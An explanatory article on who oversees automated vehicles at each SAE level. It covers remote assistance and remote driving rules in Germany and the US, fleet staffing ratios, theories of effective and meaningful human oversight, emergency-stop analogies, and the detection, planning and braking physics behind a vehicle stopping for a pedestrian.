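# Oversight of automated vehicles by external road users

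## Who supervises the vehicle at each level of automation

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Its driver, if it has one, and the staff of the company that operates it have defined ways to correct what it does. External road users are people on or beside the road who are not in the vehicle and do not work for its operator, such as pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers, police officers and fire crews. They can also make the vehicle slow down, stop or take another path, most simply by standing in front of it. How important they are depends on who else is watching the road, which in turn depends on the level of automation.

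If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at the street's speed limit of 50 km/h (about 30 mph), the car will reach her in about 1.8 seconds unless something makes it brake. At that speed, it covers almost 14 metres every second.

In a Level 2 car, software steers and controls the speed while a driver supervises. The driver should already be watching the road and must brake for a pedestrian if the software does not. In a Level 3 car, the driver may lawfully be doing something else. The software can prompt the driver to take over, but it gives a few seconds' notice, which is more time than the pedestrian has, so the software must do the braking. A driverless Level 4 taxi has nobody in the driver's seat. A worker in a distant operations centre may be able to send the car guidance, but is probably not watching that street, and an exchange with the centre takes seconds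 anyway, so the software must again do the braking.

The pedestrian did the same thing in front of all three cars, but only the Level 2 car had a person responsible for noticing her.

### How the levels divide the driving

Standard J3016, published by the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how much of the "dynamic driving task" the system performs on a sustained basis. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides this task into steering and speed control, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous where necessary. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards a vehicle's level because it acts only for a moment, so a car that brakes by itself for a pedestrian may still be Level 0. From Level 3 upwards, the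 system performs the whole task while it is active, and the standard reserves the term "automated driving system" for these levels.

Every system below Level 5 has a limited operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its maker designed it to drive. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) lists road geometry, weather and time of day among the usual parameters. A commercial service's domain also depends on permits. Waymo runs driverless taxis in six US cities. In a January 2026 filing to its Californian regulator, it reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved a larger domain in November 2025, with San Diego and Sacramento among the additions.

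When a driverless vehicle reaches the edge of its domain or a component fails, it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a stable, stationary state that minimises the risk of a crash. The manoeuvre that brings the vehicle there is the minimal risk manoeuvre. The German definition in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/29875*, a committee text for the country's 2021 law on autonomous driving, adds that the vehicle should stop in the safest place possible. Braking for a pedestrian is part of the ordinary driving task rather than a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the car moves on once the road is clear.

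The entries below on monitoring and takeover follow *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the research service of the German parliament.

| SAE level | Who monitors the road | Who must intervene, and how fast | Who can intervene from a distance | What a person outside can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver, at once | No one, unless the car has remote driving equipment | Signal to the driver; step out and rely on the driver to brake |
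| 1: system steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver, at once | As at Level 0 | As at Level 0 |
| 2: system steers and controls speed | Driver, constantly | Driver, at once and without a prompt | As at Level 0 | Signal to the driver; stepping out may also trigger a response from the system |
| 3: system drives in certain situations | System, while active | Driver, when the system requests it, usually with a few seconds' notice | As at Level 0 | Stepping out triggers a response from the system; the driver may not see a signal |
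| 4: system drives within its domain | System | No person; the system reaches a minimal risk condition by itself | Remote assistant; in Germany the technical supervisor; in some fleets a remote driver | Stepping out triggers a response from the system; there may be no driver to signal to |
| 5: system drives wherever a competent driver could | System | No person, under any conditions | In principle as at Level 4 | In principle as at Level 4 |

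At Level 2, the driver must supervise the vehicle for the whole trip, whatever the product is called. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, sometimes for an hour without a mistake, so Level 2 can look more automated than it is. But the definition requires the system to recognise all of its own limits only at Level 4. A Level 2 system may miss a pedestrian and give no warning, and then the only protection is a driver who is already watching the road. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on an inquiry the US senator opened in February 2026, points out that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still requires constant human supervision.

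At Level 3 the driver becomes what SAE calls a fallback-ready user. Section 1b of the German Road Traffic Act allows the driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls, but requires them to stay alert enough to resume driving without delay, either when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the system is no longer working within its intended use. Because fallback users must be available but need not watch the road constantly, they are of little help to somebody who steps out 25 metres ahead.

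Few people will encounter Level 3 automation soon, at least in Germany. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had obtained approval for Level 3 systems in series-production cars, but early in 2026 both announced that they would drop them. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages attributed this to high cost and low demand. The practical distinction on German roads is now between Level 2, where a driver has to watch everything, and Level 4 pilot projects.

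Level 5 removes the limits of the operational design domain, so the system would have to cope with every condition in which an ordinarily capable person can drive. Shi and colleagues report that researchers and practitioners agree current systems cannot handle everything a human driver in the vehicle can. Level 5 is still only a definition, useful for marking the end of the scale. Even official documents use the term loosely. The parliamentary briefing gives the robotaxi as its example of Level 5 but elsewhere classes the robotaxis that German manufacturers plan for 2026 as Level 4. Level 4 is correct, because a taxi that may drive only in approved parts of a city has a limited operational design domain.

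### Advice from a distance and driving from a distance

When a vehicle has no driver on board, a person elsewhere can still help operate it, and J3016 distinguishes two ways of doing so. In remote assistance, a human gives the vehicle information or advice when it encounters a situation it cannot manage, and the vehicle continues to perform the driving task. In remote driving, a human performs part or all of that task in real time, using the steering, brakes and accelerator. Wolf and colleagues add a category between the two, remote intervention, for single commands that override the system but do not amount to driving: releasing the vehicle to continue, ordering it to a safe stop, switching it off, or sounding the horn.

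Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the United States, is a clear case of assistance. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the company's specialists offer context when a truck requests it, for example at an unusual road closure, and the truck acts on a suggestion only when it can do so safely. By design, the specialists cannot steer or brake the truck. If nobody answers, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the motorway.

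All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned gave similar assurances that the vehicle would disregard dangerous advice. If so, a remote worker could not direct a robotaxi into a person standing in its way. However, Markey's office cites an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which found that a Waymo vehicle had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. One case doesn't establish a failure rate, but it shows that remote advice can affect what the vehicle does in traffic and that the onboard check does not catch every error.

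German law separates the two kinds of help more strictly than most operators' own terms do. According to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in defined operating areas since July 2021, provided a natural person acts as technical supervisor and can intervene in an emergency. The supervisor's powers are narrow. Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren* lists them as clearing a manoeuvre, specifying one, and deactivating the vehicle, which plans and carries out all of its own steering. The supervisor can also send the vehicle into a minimal risk condition. The requirement of a natural person has become disputed as fleets grow. Bitkom, which represents the digital industry, argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the law should also let a legal person, in effect a company, hold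 the post.

Germany later introduced separate rules for remote driving. The *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), issued by the transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Verkehr), allows it in approved areas of the public road from 1 December 2025. The person at the remote controls is legally the driver for as long as they control the vehicle or should be controlling it. They must be at least 21, have held a licence for three years, work for the vehicle's keeper and be physically in Germany, and they may drive only one vehicle at a time. The rules expire at the end of November 2030. *Germany*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes them as a trial with a disputed legal basis, which the conference of transport ministers had declared unsuitable in October 2024.

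The ordinance also shows why distance is a much harder problem for a remote driver than for an adviser. It allows a total delay of up to 0.2 seconds from camera to screen and from the controls back to the vehicle. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres in that time without anyone controlling it. If the total delay, L, exceeds 0.2 seconds, the driver must slow down until this blind distance is no longer than it was at 0.2 seconds. The permitted speed is then the current speed multiplied by 0.2/L, so with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a driver travelling at 50 km/h must slow to 40 km/h.

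Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Doubled for the round trip, both would exceed the German threshold, though Waymo's measure and the German one differ in detail. Delay matters less for remote assistance, because the car keeps braking and steering while the advice is on its way. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey is more concerned, and notes that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

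Some operators have both tools. In a letter published together with Interiano's, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for its robotaxis. Staff may take control only when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph, so that a badly placed car need not wait for someone to fetch it. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, and reports that no one has used it outside training. Vay, a German company, has built its business on remote driving alone. Hans and colleagues, two of whom list Vay as an affiliation, studied its drivers on public roads in Las Vegas and found that their efficiency, measured in kilometres covered per minute, levelled off after about 400 kilometres of practice.

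### How many vehicles one remote worker serves

German law limits each remote driver to one vehicle at a time. Each remote assistance agent covers far more, but among large operators only Waymo has published enough to estimate how many. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent.

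The ratio somewhat overstates how many vehicles each agent covers, because not all 3,000 vehicles run at once. Weekly totals avoid this problem. Waymo's vehicles drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 agent-hours a week, which is one hour for roughly every 340 miles or 34 rides. Even if agents were busy for their entire shifts, each ride would get less than two minutes of human attention on average. The true figure must be lower, since agents also wait for work and deal with collisions and dirty cabins.

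Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, stresses in a letter from the same set as Interiano's that agents do not continuously watch a vehicle or a group of vehicles. A car sends a request, an available agent answers, usually within seconds, and the agent then returns to a common pool. Most requests lapse because the car solves the problem before anyone replies. He adds that the requests are not meant to help with avoiding collisions in real time. The 43-to-1 ratio therefore does not describe supervision of a car's encounter with a pedestrian at the kerb.

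Companies other than Waymo publish few staffing figures. Tesla names two centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but gives no headcount, and May Mobility, a shuttle operator, says only that its staff is relatively small. Waymo keeps its exact ratio of agents to vehicles confidential. Human Progress (2026), a secondary source, reports that China used to require about one remote operator for every three vehicles and that regulators have since loosened the rule.

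All seven companies also declined to disclose how often remote staff step in. The senator's office argues that frequent help would undermine their claims of autonomy. McNamara considers the number of requests immaterial because so many resolve themselves. He has the stronger argument on classification, since under J3016 a car that often asks for advice does not drop a level as long as it still does the driving itself. But the frequency of requests also determines how long a car waits when many need help at once, and the public has no figures on that.

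### What remains for people outside

Between Level 2 and Level 4, the table's columns on supervision from the driver's seat become empty, while the last column hardly changes. A pedestrian can still bring the car to a halt. When the car is a driverless taxi, she may be the only person paying attention to it at that moment, yet nobody has assigned her a task. The standard's list of human roles, as Wolf and colleagues summarise it, includes passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher, remote assistant and driver, but not external road users.

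The rules treat external road users as people whom others must protect or talk to. The German ordinance requires remote drivers to be trained in communicating with other road users and the police, and its minimal risk condition must take the safety of third parties into account. Wolf and colleagues want control centres to accept emergency calls from outside the vehicle as well as from inside. Outsiders can use these channels to reach someone responsible. Doing so, or stepping into the road, counts as influence, meaning any effect on what the vehicle does. Oversight also requires monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the risks it creates, and a passer-by may lack the knowledge or intention to do this.

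A pedestrian often cannot tell which kind of vehicle is approaching. A Tesla in Austin may have a driver who must watch the road, or it may belong to the driverless service that the company has run there since June 2025. A person behind the wheel of a test car may be a safety driver who supervises the whole trip, while a person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car may be reading. An empty driver's seat does not prove that a car is driving itself, because some of the Vay cars in Las Vegas had nobody on board but were driven remotely by a person at a desk with three screens. Unless the car has a lamp that marks automated driving, the pedestrian has to guess. If she mistakes a Level 2 car for a robotaxi, she may rely on software that its maker intended for use only with a driver watching the road.

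## Whether influence from outside counts as oversight

When a pedestrian stops a driverless taxi, she does something that a company might otherwise employ a safety operator to do. Whether this makes her an overseer matters in practice because companies and regulators treat human oversight as a safeguard. If everyone on the pavement counted as an overseer, a company could claim that thousands of people it does not employ supervise its fleet every day. After a crash, it could also ask why none of them had stepped in.

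### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They describe oversight as one or more people supervising a system, typically with the authority to change how it operates or what effects it has. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

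Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Standing in front of a car becomes a pseudo-option if its sensors miss the person, who, unlike someone pressing a broken button, could be injured.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that averts it. This knowledge can be incomplete, but it should normally include the system's state and how an intervention will affect it. Self-control means being able to choose any available action and carry it out. A worker loses it if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that nobody could stay attentive. A reflex still counts as self-control, as when someone hits a stop button milliseconds before a robot would have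 injured a colleague. The last condition, fitting intentions, requires the person to want to reduce risk while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others.

The conditions can be met to varying degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The table applies them to five people who might meet a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat. Its entries are judgements about typical cases.

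| Person | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Can make the car slow or stop if it detects her; cannot choose what it does next | Knows where she is going; rarely knows what the car has detected | Usually, but not if she is a small child or drunk | Wants to get across safely; has no reason to think about the car's other risks |
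| Bystander who sees someone under a stopped car | Weak: can block one direction, shout or phone, but cannot order the car to stay still | Knows the most important fact; may not know how to reach the operator | Usually, unless shock gets in the way | Yes |
| School crossing guard | Can stop the car with her body; her sign works only if the system recognises it | Knows the crossing and the children well, the software hardly at all | Yes | Yes towards the children; less clearly towards passengers and the traffic behind |
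| Police officer | Has legal authority over traffic, but the car or a remote worker must understand the order | Knows the scene; may not know how the car will respond | Usually, though a chaotic scene divides attention | Usually, though clearing a road or catching a suspect may compete |
| Man who blocks a taxi to frighten its passengers | Strong for as long as he stays there | Good: he knows that the car will stop and that stepping aside would end the danger | Yes | No |

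The man who blocks the taxi meets every condition at least as well as the bystander does, except the one on intentions. Sterz and colleagues hold that the other three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so on their account he is fully responsible for what he does to the passengers but useless as an overseer. Their example is a racist official who oversees a university's admissions software and uses the full power of the post to create risk, overriding the software whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Similarly, a design that gives outsiders more power over a vehicle without checking their intentions helps both the bystander and the man who blocks the taxi.

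A well-meaning bystander may know something that the car's sensors have missed, but she can do little about it. Perez (2026) gives a similar example in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law allocates the power to halt machines. In an imagined kitchen, a software agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person at home is a child who has no account with the system and no switch to press. The danger on the road is real. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

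Emergency crews may not know enough about a vehicle to oversee it effectively. Perez recounts the disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. A train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood overnight on a slope above the town, held by hand brakes and air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. The firefighters had power over the train and intended to make it safe, but apparently did not know what was keeping it still.

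The four conditions leave one matter open. They state when an overseer is effective, not which people are overseers in the first place.

### A role that somebody has to assign

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, March 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that they should. The paper drew on a seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law.

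The word "deliberate" sets a strict requirement. They explain that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and must be explicitly assigned. Somebody must designate the overseers, train them and give them a place in an organisation, which nobody does for an ordinary pedestrian.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight halts or corrects individual outputs before they cause harm. In a driverless fleet the nearest equivalent is the remote worker, but this layer is thin where workers answer requests and do not watch continuously, as at Waymo.
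- Systemic oversight examines behaviour over many tasks and leads to retraining or redesign. An engineer might notice from a month of trips that the cars brake late for people pushing bicycles.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer at an operator might find that cars are breaking a permit condition and insist on a change to the software.

In their scheme, the pedestrian belongs to the "task layer", which contains the activity under supervision and is separate from the oversight layers. Their template for describing this layer includes the people who use the AI system, interact with it directly or are affected by it. A woman crossing in front of a robotaxi is one of these people, so she is part of what the overseers should be watching.

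Their categories describe roles, however, and one person can fill several. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool can also oversee it by overriding its errors and reporting them. A road user could in principle do the same if somebody gave her the job. Of the five people in the table, the crossing guard may be the easiest to imagine doing this, because she already has a post and instructions, although they concern children and traffic rather than driving software. If the city asked her to report robotaxis that yield badly, and the operator gave her a way to contact someone who could act on her reports, she would also have an oversight role.

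### Whether the exclusion is right

Suppose a woman crosses the road and a robotaxi brakes for her. The delay keeps the taxi from hitting a cyclist who has fallen around the next corner. The woman has prevented a crash without knowing it. Calling this oversight would make the term too broad to be useful, and the 2026 definition rightly excludes it.

Now suppose that she sees the cyclist on the ground, realises that the taxi is not slowing and steps into the road with her arms raised. The taxi stops. If oversight is something that people do, she seems to have done it, because she observed the system, judged the risk, made a decision and intervened, which is the sequence Gaube and colleagues use to describe the oversight process. They also judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, and here it did. Sterz and colleagues say only that an overseer "typically" has authority,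 so their description would be easier to stretch to her.

The best reason not to count a passer-by's influence as oversight is that nobody can rely on one being there. A safeguard has to be available whenever it is needed, and at three in the morning the street may be empty. An operator that counted passers-by in its safety case would be relying on people it has not trained and cannot summon. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of oversight structures can create an illusion of control, and treating passers-by as a safeguard would be an extreme example.

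Not counting a pedestrian as an overseer also protects her from being blamed for failing at a job when she stays on the kerb. Perez cites legal scholars who use the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine without really controlling it. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. They also point out that pedestrians become involved with automated vehicles without having chosen to. A duty to oversee would require these people to step in front of cars.

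These reasons concern the role of overseer and do not reduce the value of her act. A swimmer who pulls a drowning child out of a pool has done a lifeguard's work, but the pool still needs as many lifeguards even if good swimmers sometimes visit. The 2026 definition is therefore right for deciding what an operator may count as oversight, but it would do harm if designers concluded from it that what outsiders notice does not matter. Gaube and colleagues themselves give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to order the retraining of a model. Complaining does not make the patients overseers, but it gives the officer information that would otherwise be missing.

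### Whose reasons the vehicle responds to

Meaningful human control concerns the whole arrangement of people and machines, not just what one person can do to one car. The idea comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics feared a "responsibility gap", meaning harm that nobody could properly answer for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the idea into two necessary conditions that designers could work with.

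The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does, so that its behaviour can be traced to someone who can answer for it. A remote worker who does not understand traffic rules would not meet the tracing condition, and a pedestrian usually would not either. She may be the immediate cause of the vehicle stopping when she steps into the road, but she does not know how the software works and has not accepted responsibility for it.

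Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain tracking with the example of a thermometer, whose mercury tracks temperature alone because it rises and falls with temperature and not with humidity. A robotaxi that stops for anybody in its path similarly tracks whether someone is there, but not why. It stops both for a woman who has the right of way and for a man who wants to frighten the passengers. It does track one reason that covers both cases, which is that cars should not run people over. Lawmakers and designers hold that reason, as does the person in front of the car. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, distinguish such "distal" reasons, held by people further up the chain of design and operation, from the "proximal" reasons of the driver. If extended to people outside the car, the distinction fits the robotaxi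 well, because the car responds to a general rule about pedestrians and hardly at all to what a particular pedestrian is trying to do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition refers to the people who design and deploy the system, so passengers and pedestrians count only as far as those people take them into account. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, restate the condition more broadly, as responsiveness to the reasons of humans in the environment where the system operates, which includes pedestrians. This broader version makes a pedestrian's reasons count, but does not specify how much they weigh against a passenger's when the two conflict.

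A passenger may be late for a flight when a pedestrian wants to cross. At a crossing where she has priority, traffic law requires the car to yield. If she steps out in the middle of the block, the law may favor the passenger, but the car should still brake because she could die, while he would only miss his flight. Suryana and colleagues sort reasons into moral ones such as respecting regulations, strategic ones such as going home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. If moral reasons outrank the rest, cases like this are fairly easy to decide.

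The ranking no longer settles what the car should do when a man stands in front of the taxi and threatens the passenger. The passenger's safety is now also at stake. The man's purpose deserves no weight, but his safety still does, and his intention to frighten someone does not license the car to run him over. Two moral reasons therefore conflict, and the tracking condition cannot decide between them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that designers address such conflicts in advance by specifying a "moral operational design domain", which covers the circumstances in which a system ought to operate as well as those in which it technically can. The proposal rightly places the decision before anybody is standing in the road, but pedestrians have a say in it only if the designers ask them.

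Researchers have mostly questioned drivers rather than people outside the car. Suryana and colleagues analysed interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving". The drivers described 26 instances in which the car's braking felt safe, and in seven of these the car had not braked as they wanted. Two of those drivers felt safe because they could take over at once, and one of them kept a foot near the accelerator to do so. A person in front of the car lacks this source of reassurance because she cannot reach the pedals.

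George and colleagues tested 24 drivers in a simulator. The automation steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect, so only the driver could prevent the crash. Drivers felt less in control when the steering resisted their corrections. The sample was small and young, and the authors treat the results as preliminary. The motorcyclist was simulated, so the experiment could not measure what control means to the person the car is about to hit.

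Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) examine city traffic in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*. They argue that every strategy so far proposed for coordinating automated vehicles with other road users damages some human value, such as safety, democracy or accountability, and that this damage can be interpreted as a lack of meaningful human control. Their argument also applies to a car that always yields, which protects the pedestrian but may respond very little to the passenger's reasons. A rule that kept pedestrians off the carriageway would reverse the problem. Even with better sensors, people would still have to choose between the two by deciding who has to adapt to whom.

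### The escalator button

Anyone may press the red button to stop an escalator, but bystanders have no equivalent for a robotaxi. Perez uses this button as the simplest case in his theory of stopping. The hazard is in plain view, stopping is generally safe, and pressing the button requires no special knowledge. The law punishes misuse afterwards. Even so, the button fails in two opposite ways.

A stop button that anyone can press may go unused in an emergency. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him, and two pulled at him briefly before moving on, but none pressed the marked stop button nearby. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days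 later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes, though two incidents cannot prove that the campaign worked.

People may also press an emergency stop button for no good reason, and the sudden halt can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London's railway byelaws make it an offence to activate an emergency system without reasonable cause, but a fine deters only people who can be identified. Since anyone may press the button, it can be impossible to establish afterwards who did.

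A stop that anyone can trigger is much less suitable for a car in traffic than for a machine with a stop button. Pressing a button is safe, but a pedestrian usually has to put her own body in front of a car that may not have detected her. A button press also has only one meaning, while a person standing in the road may be crossing, waiting for a friend, directing traffic or making a threat, and the software has to infer which from her position and movements.

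Once somebody has pressed the stop button, an escalator normally stays still until staff restart it, but a car that has stopped for someone in its path may drive on when the road ahead is clear. A bystander who wants to keep the car still because someone is lying underneath may therefore have to stay in front of it instead of going for help.

Where the machine stops matters too. Unlike an escalator, which is always in the same place, a car may stop on tram tracks or across the exit of a fire station, and the vehicles behind it have to brake as well. In this respect it is closer to a train, and railways long ago moved away from letting passengers stop trains directly. On current British carriages, according to Perez, the passenger alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations it sends a message, and the driver decides whether to stop at once or continue to a place where people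 can get off safely. This reduces the harm that a malicious pull can do, but deliberate activations still disrupt services. One British operator recorded 219 of them in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

The railway's solution also has a weakness, because passengers need to know that someone has received their message. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and the passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A robotaxi operator that lets the public request a stop will need staff or software to acknowledge requests quickly, or people will stand in the road instead.

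Perez separates stopping from oversight. Stopping is narrower because it is a last resort and does not involve continuous supervision, but it is also broader because a machine can stop itself with no human involved. An escalator rider who presses the stop button need not oversee the escalator before or afterwards. The law gives her the power to stop it but no duty to watch it, and a well-designed external stop on a vehicle would put a bystander in roughly the same position.

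### Influence, control and oversight

A person can influence a vehicle without meaning to, for example when a taxi brakes for a pedestrian who is looking at her phone as she crosses.

A person has control, and not just influence, when they can choose an outcome and count on the vehicle to produce it. Control always concerns a particular behaviour, so a man who blocks a taxi controls whether it moves forward but not where it goes, while a remote driver controls steering and speed. A pedestrian's influence becomes control as she learns how the car behaves, because once she is sure it will stop, she can decide to make it stop. Control in this everyday sense does not depend on the person's motives, unlike meaningful human control, which depends on moral reasons and on someone who can answer for the system.

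People oversee a system only if someone has assigned them to monitor it and reduce its risks. They need some control over it, though not necessarily at the moment of danger. An engineer who reviews last month's braking data and changes the software oversees the fleet, even though she may be unable to stop the taxi outside her office. Someone who blocks that taxi's path can stop it, but this is not oversight because nobody has assigned them that task.

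A bystander who sees someone under an automated car and intervenes to protect them has no oversight role. If she phones the operator and a worker keeps the car still, the worker is exercising oversight, acting on what only the bystander could see.

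## How a person in the road makes the vehicle stop

When a pedestrian steps in front of an automated vehicle, the vehicle stops only if its sensors detect her and its software works out what she is and where she is heading. The software then has to plan a lower speed, and the brakes have to act while there is still enough road to stop. The car then has to stay stopped until she is out of the way.

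### From detection to braking

*A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a Toyota Prius that de Groot, Bertipaglia and colleagues at Delft University of Technology converted to drive among pedestrians and cyclists in low-speed places such as car parks and traffic-calmed streets.

Two lidar units on the roof sweep the surroundings with laser beams and measure the reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Two programs then search the cloud. A neural network looks for the kinds of object it learned in training, such as cars, bicycles and pedestrians. A simpler program removes the points that belong to the ground and groups the rest into clusters without trying to identify them. A man carrying a mattress may not resemble any pedestrian in the training data, but he still sticks up from the road, so the simpler program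 can find him. The uncertainty at this step is whether anything is there. If engineers make detection very sensitive, the car will brake for spray and plastic bags, but if they make it less sensitive, it will sometimes miss a person.

The system then compares the two sets of results. If both programs found an object, the system uses the network's label. It labels a cluster without a match an "unknown object". The label affects how the software predicts movement, because a bicycle in a traffic lane will probably continue along it, while a pedestrian can turn on the spot. If the label is wrong, the software can locate a person exactly and still predict the wrong position for her a second later.

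One scan shows where the woman is but not which way she is moving. A tracking filter therefore matches the objects in each scan to those in the previous one, estimates their velocities and corrects the estimates as new measurements arrive. This matching sometimes fails, and if the software treats the woman in the latest scan as a new object, it has to estimate her velocity again without using the earlier scans.

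The same filter predicts each object's motion four seconds into the future, as a spread of possible positions that widens with time. It bases this prediction on motion it has already measured, so it gives little warning when somebody standing still at the kerb steps out. De Groot and colleagues list better prediction among their future work.

The planner looks seven seconds ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds. It sketches several routes that differ in how they deal with each person: passing her on the left, passing her on the right, or staying behind her. It then refines these routes in parallel, weighing progress against smooth driving, under one strict limit. For every person j and every time step k,

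P(collision with person j at step k) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small risk that the engineers choose in advance. The car follows the cheapest route that respects the limit. This is how uncertainty slows the car down. The less certain the software is about where a woman will be in three seconds, the larger the area around her that the car has to avoid, and in a narrow street it may have no option left except to wait.

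A controller turns the chosen route into steering, throttle and brake commands and keeps the forces on the tyres within their estimated grip. If the road is more slippery than estimated, the car will need more distance to stop than planned.

In this design, the car needs no separate command to stay stopped. The planner makes a new plan from scratch ten times a second, and a stopped car stays where it is only as long as each new plan keeps it there. Once the car's data show a clear path, the next plan can set it moving. That is sensible when a pedestrian has reached the far kerb, but an error about where she has gone can also end the stop.

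In simulations with four crossing pedestrians, the Delft planner took 23.5 seconds on average to complete its route and had no collisions in 25 experiments. Autoware, a widely used open-source planner, took 27.9 seconds, collided twice and failed to arrive in time in three cases. These results don't reflect Autoware's default behaviour, which is to brake for any nearby obstacle. The researchers had reduced its safety margins and made it favour overtaking so that it could compete. The Delft planner has not yet been shown to work with real pedestrians, because the tests on a closed track used stationary obstacles and a dummy cyclist. A person can drive the car remotely in situations the software can't handle, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but the system cannot yet recognise when it needs that help.

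### How much road the vehicle needs

Even perfect software cannot stop a car at once. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the deceleration. At 13.4 m/s (30 mph) with a delay of half a second, the car covers 6.7 metres before it starts to slow. Hard braking at 6 m/s² takes another 15 metres, which makes about 22 in total. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes another 30, or about 37 in total.

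| Speed | Distance covered in 0.5 s | Total with hard braking (6 m/s²) | Total with gentle braking (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 3.4 m | 7 m | 11 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 6.7 m | 22 m | 37 m |
| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | 10.1 m | 44 m | 78 m |

A person who steps out less than 22 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 30 mph cannot make it stop before it hits her, unless it can brake harder than assumed here. She can still make it slow down. If she is 15 metres away, it will hit her at about 20 mph. Between 22 and 37 metres, she can make it stop, but the braking will jolt the passengers and may startle the driver behind. Beyond 37 metres, the vehicle can stop gently.

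The pedestrian in the opening example, who stepped off the kerb 25 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, falls into the middle range. With the same half-second delay, the car would stop two metres short of her if it braked hard, but would hit her at about 33 km/h if it braked gently.

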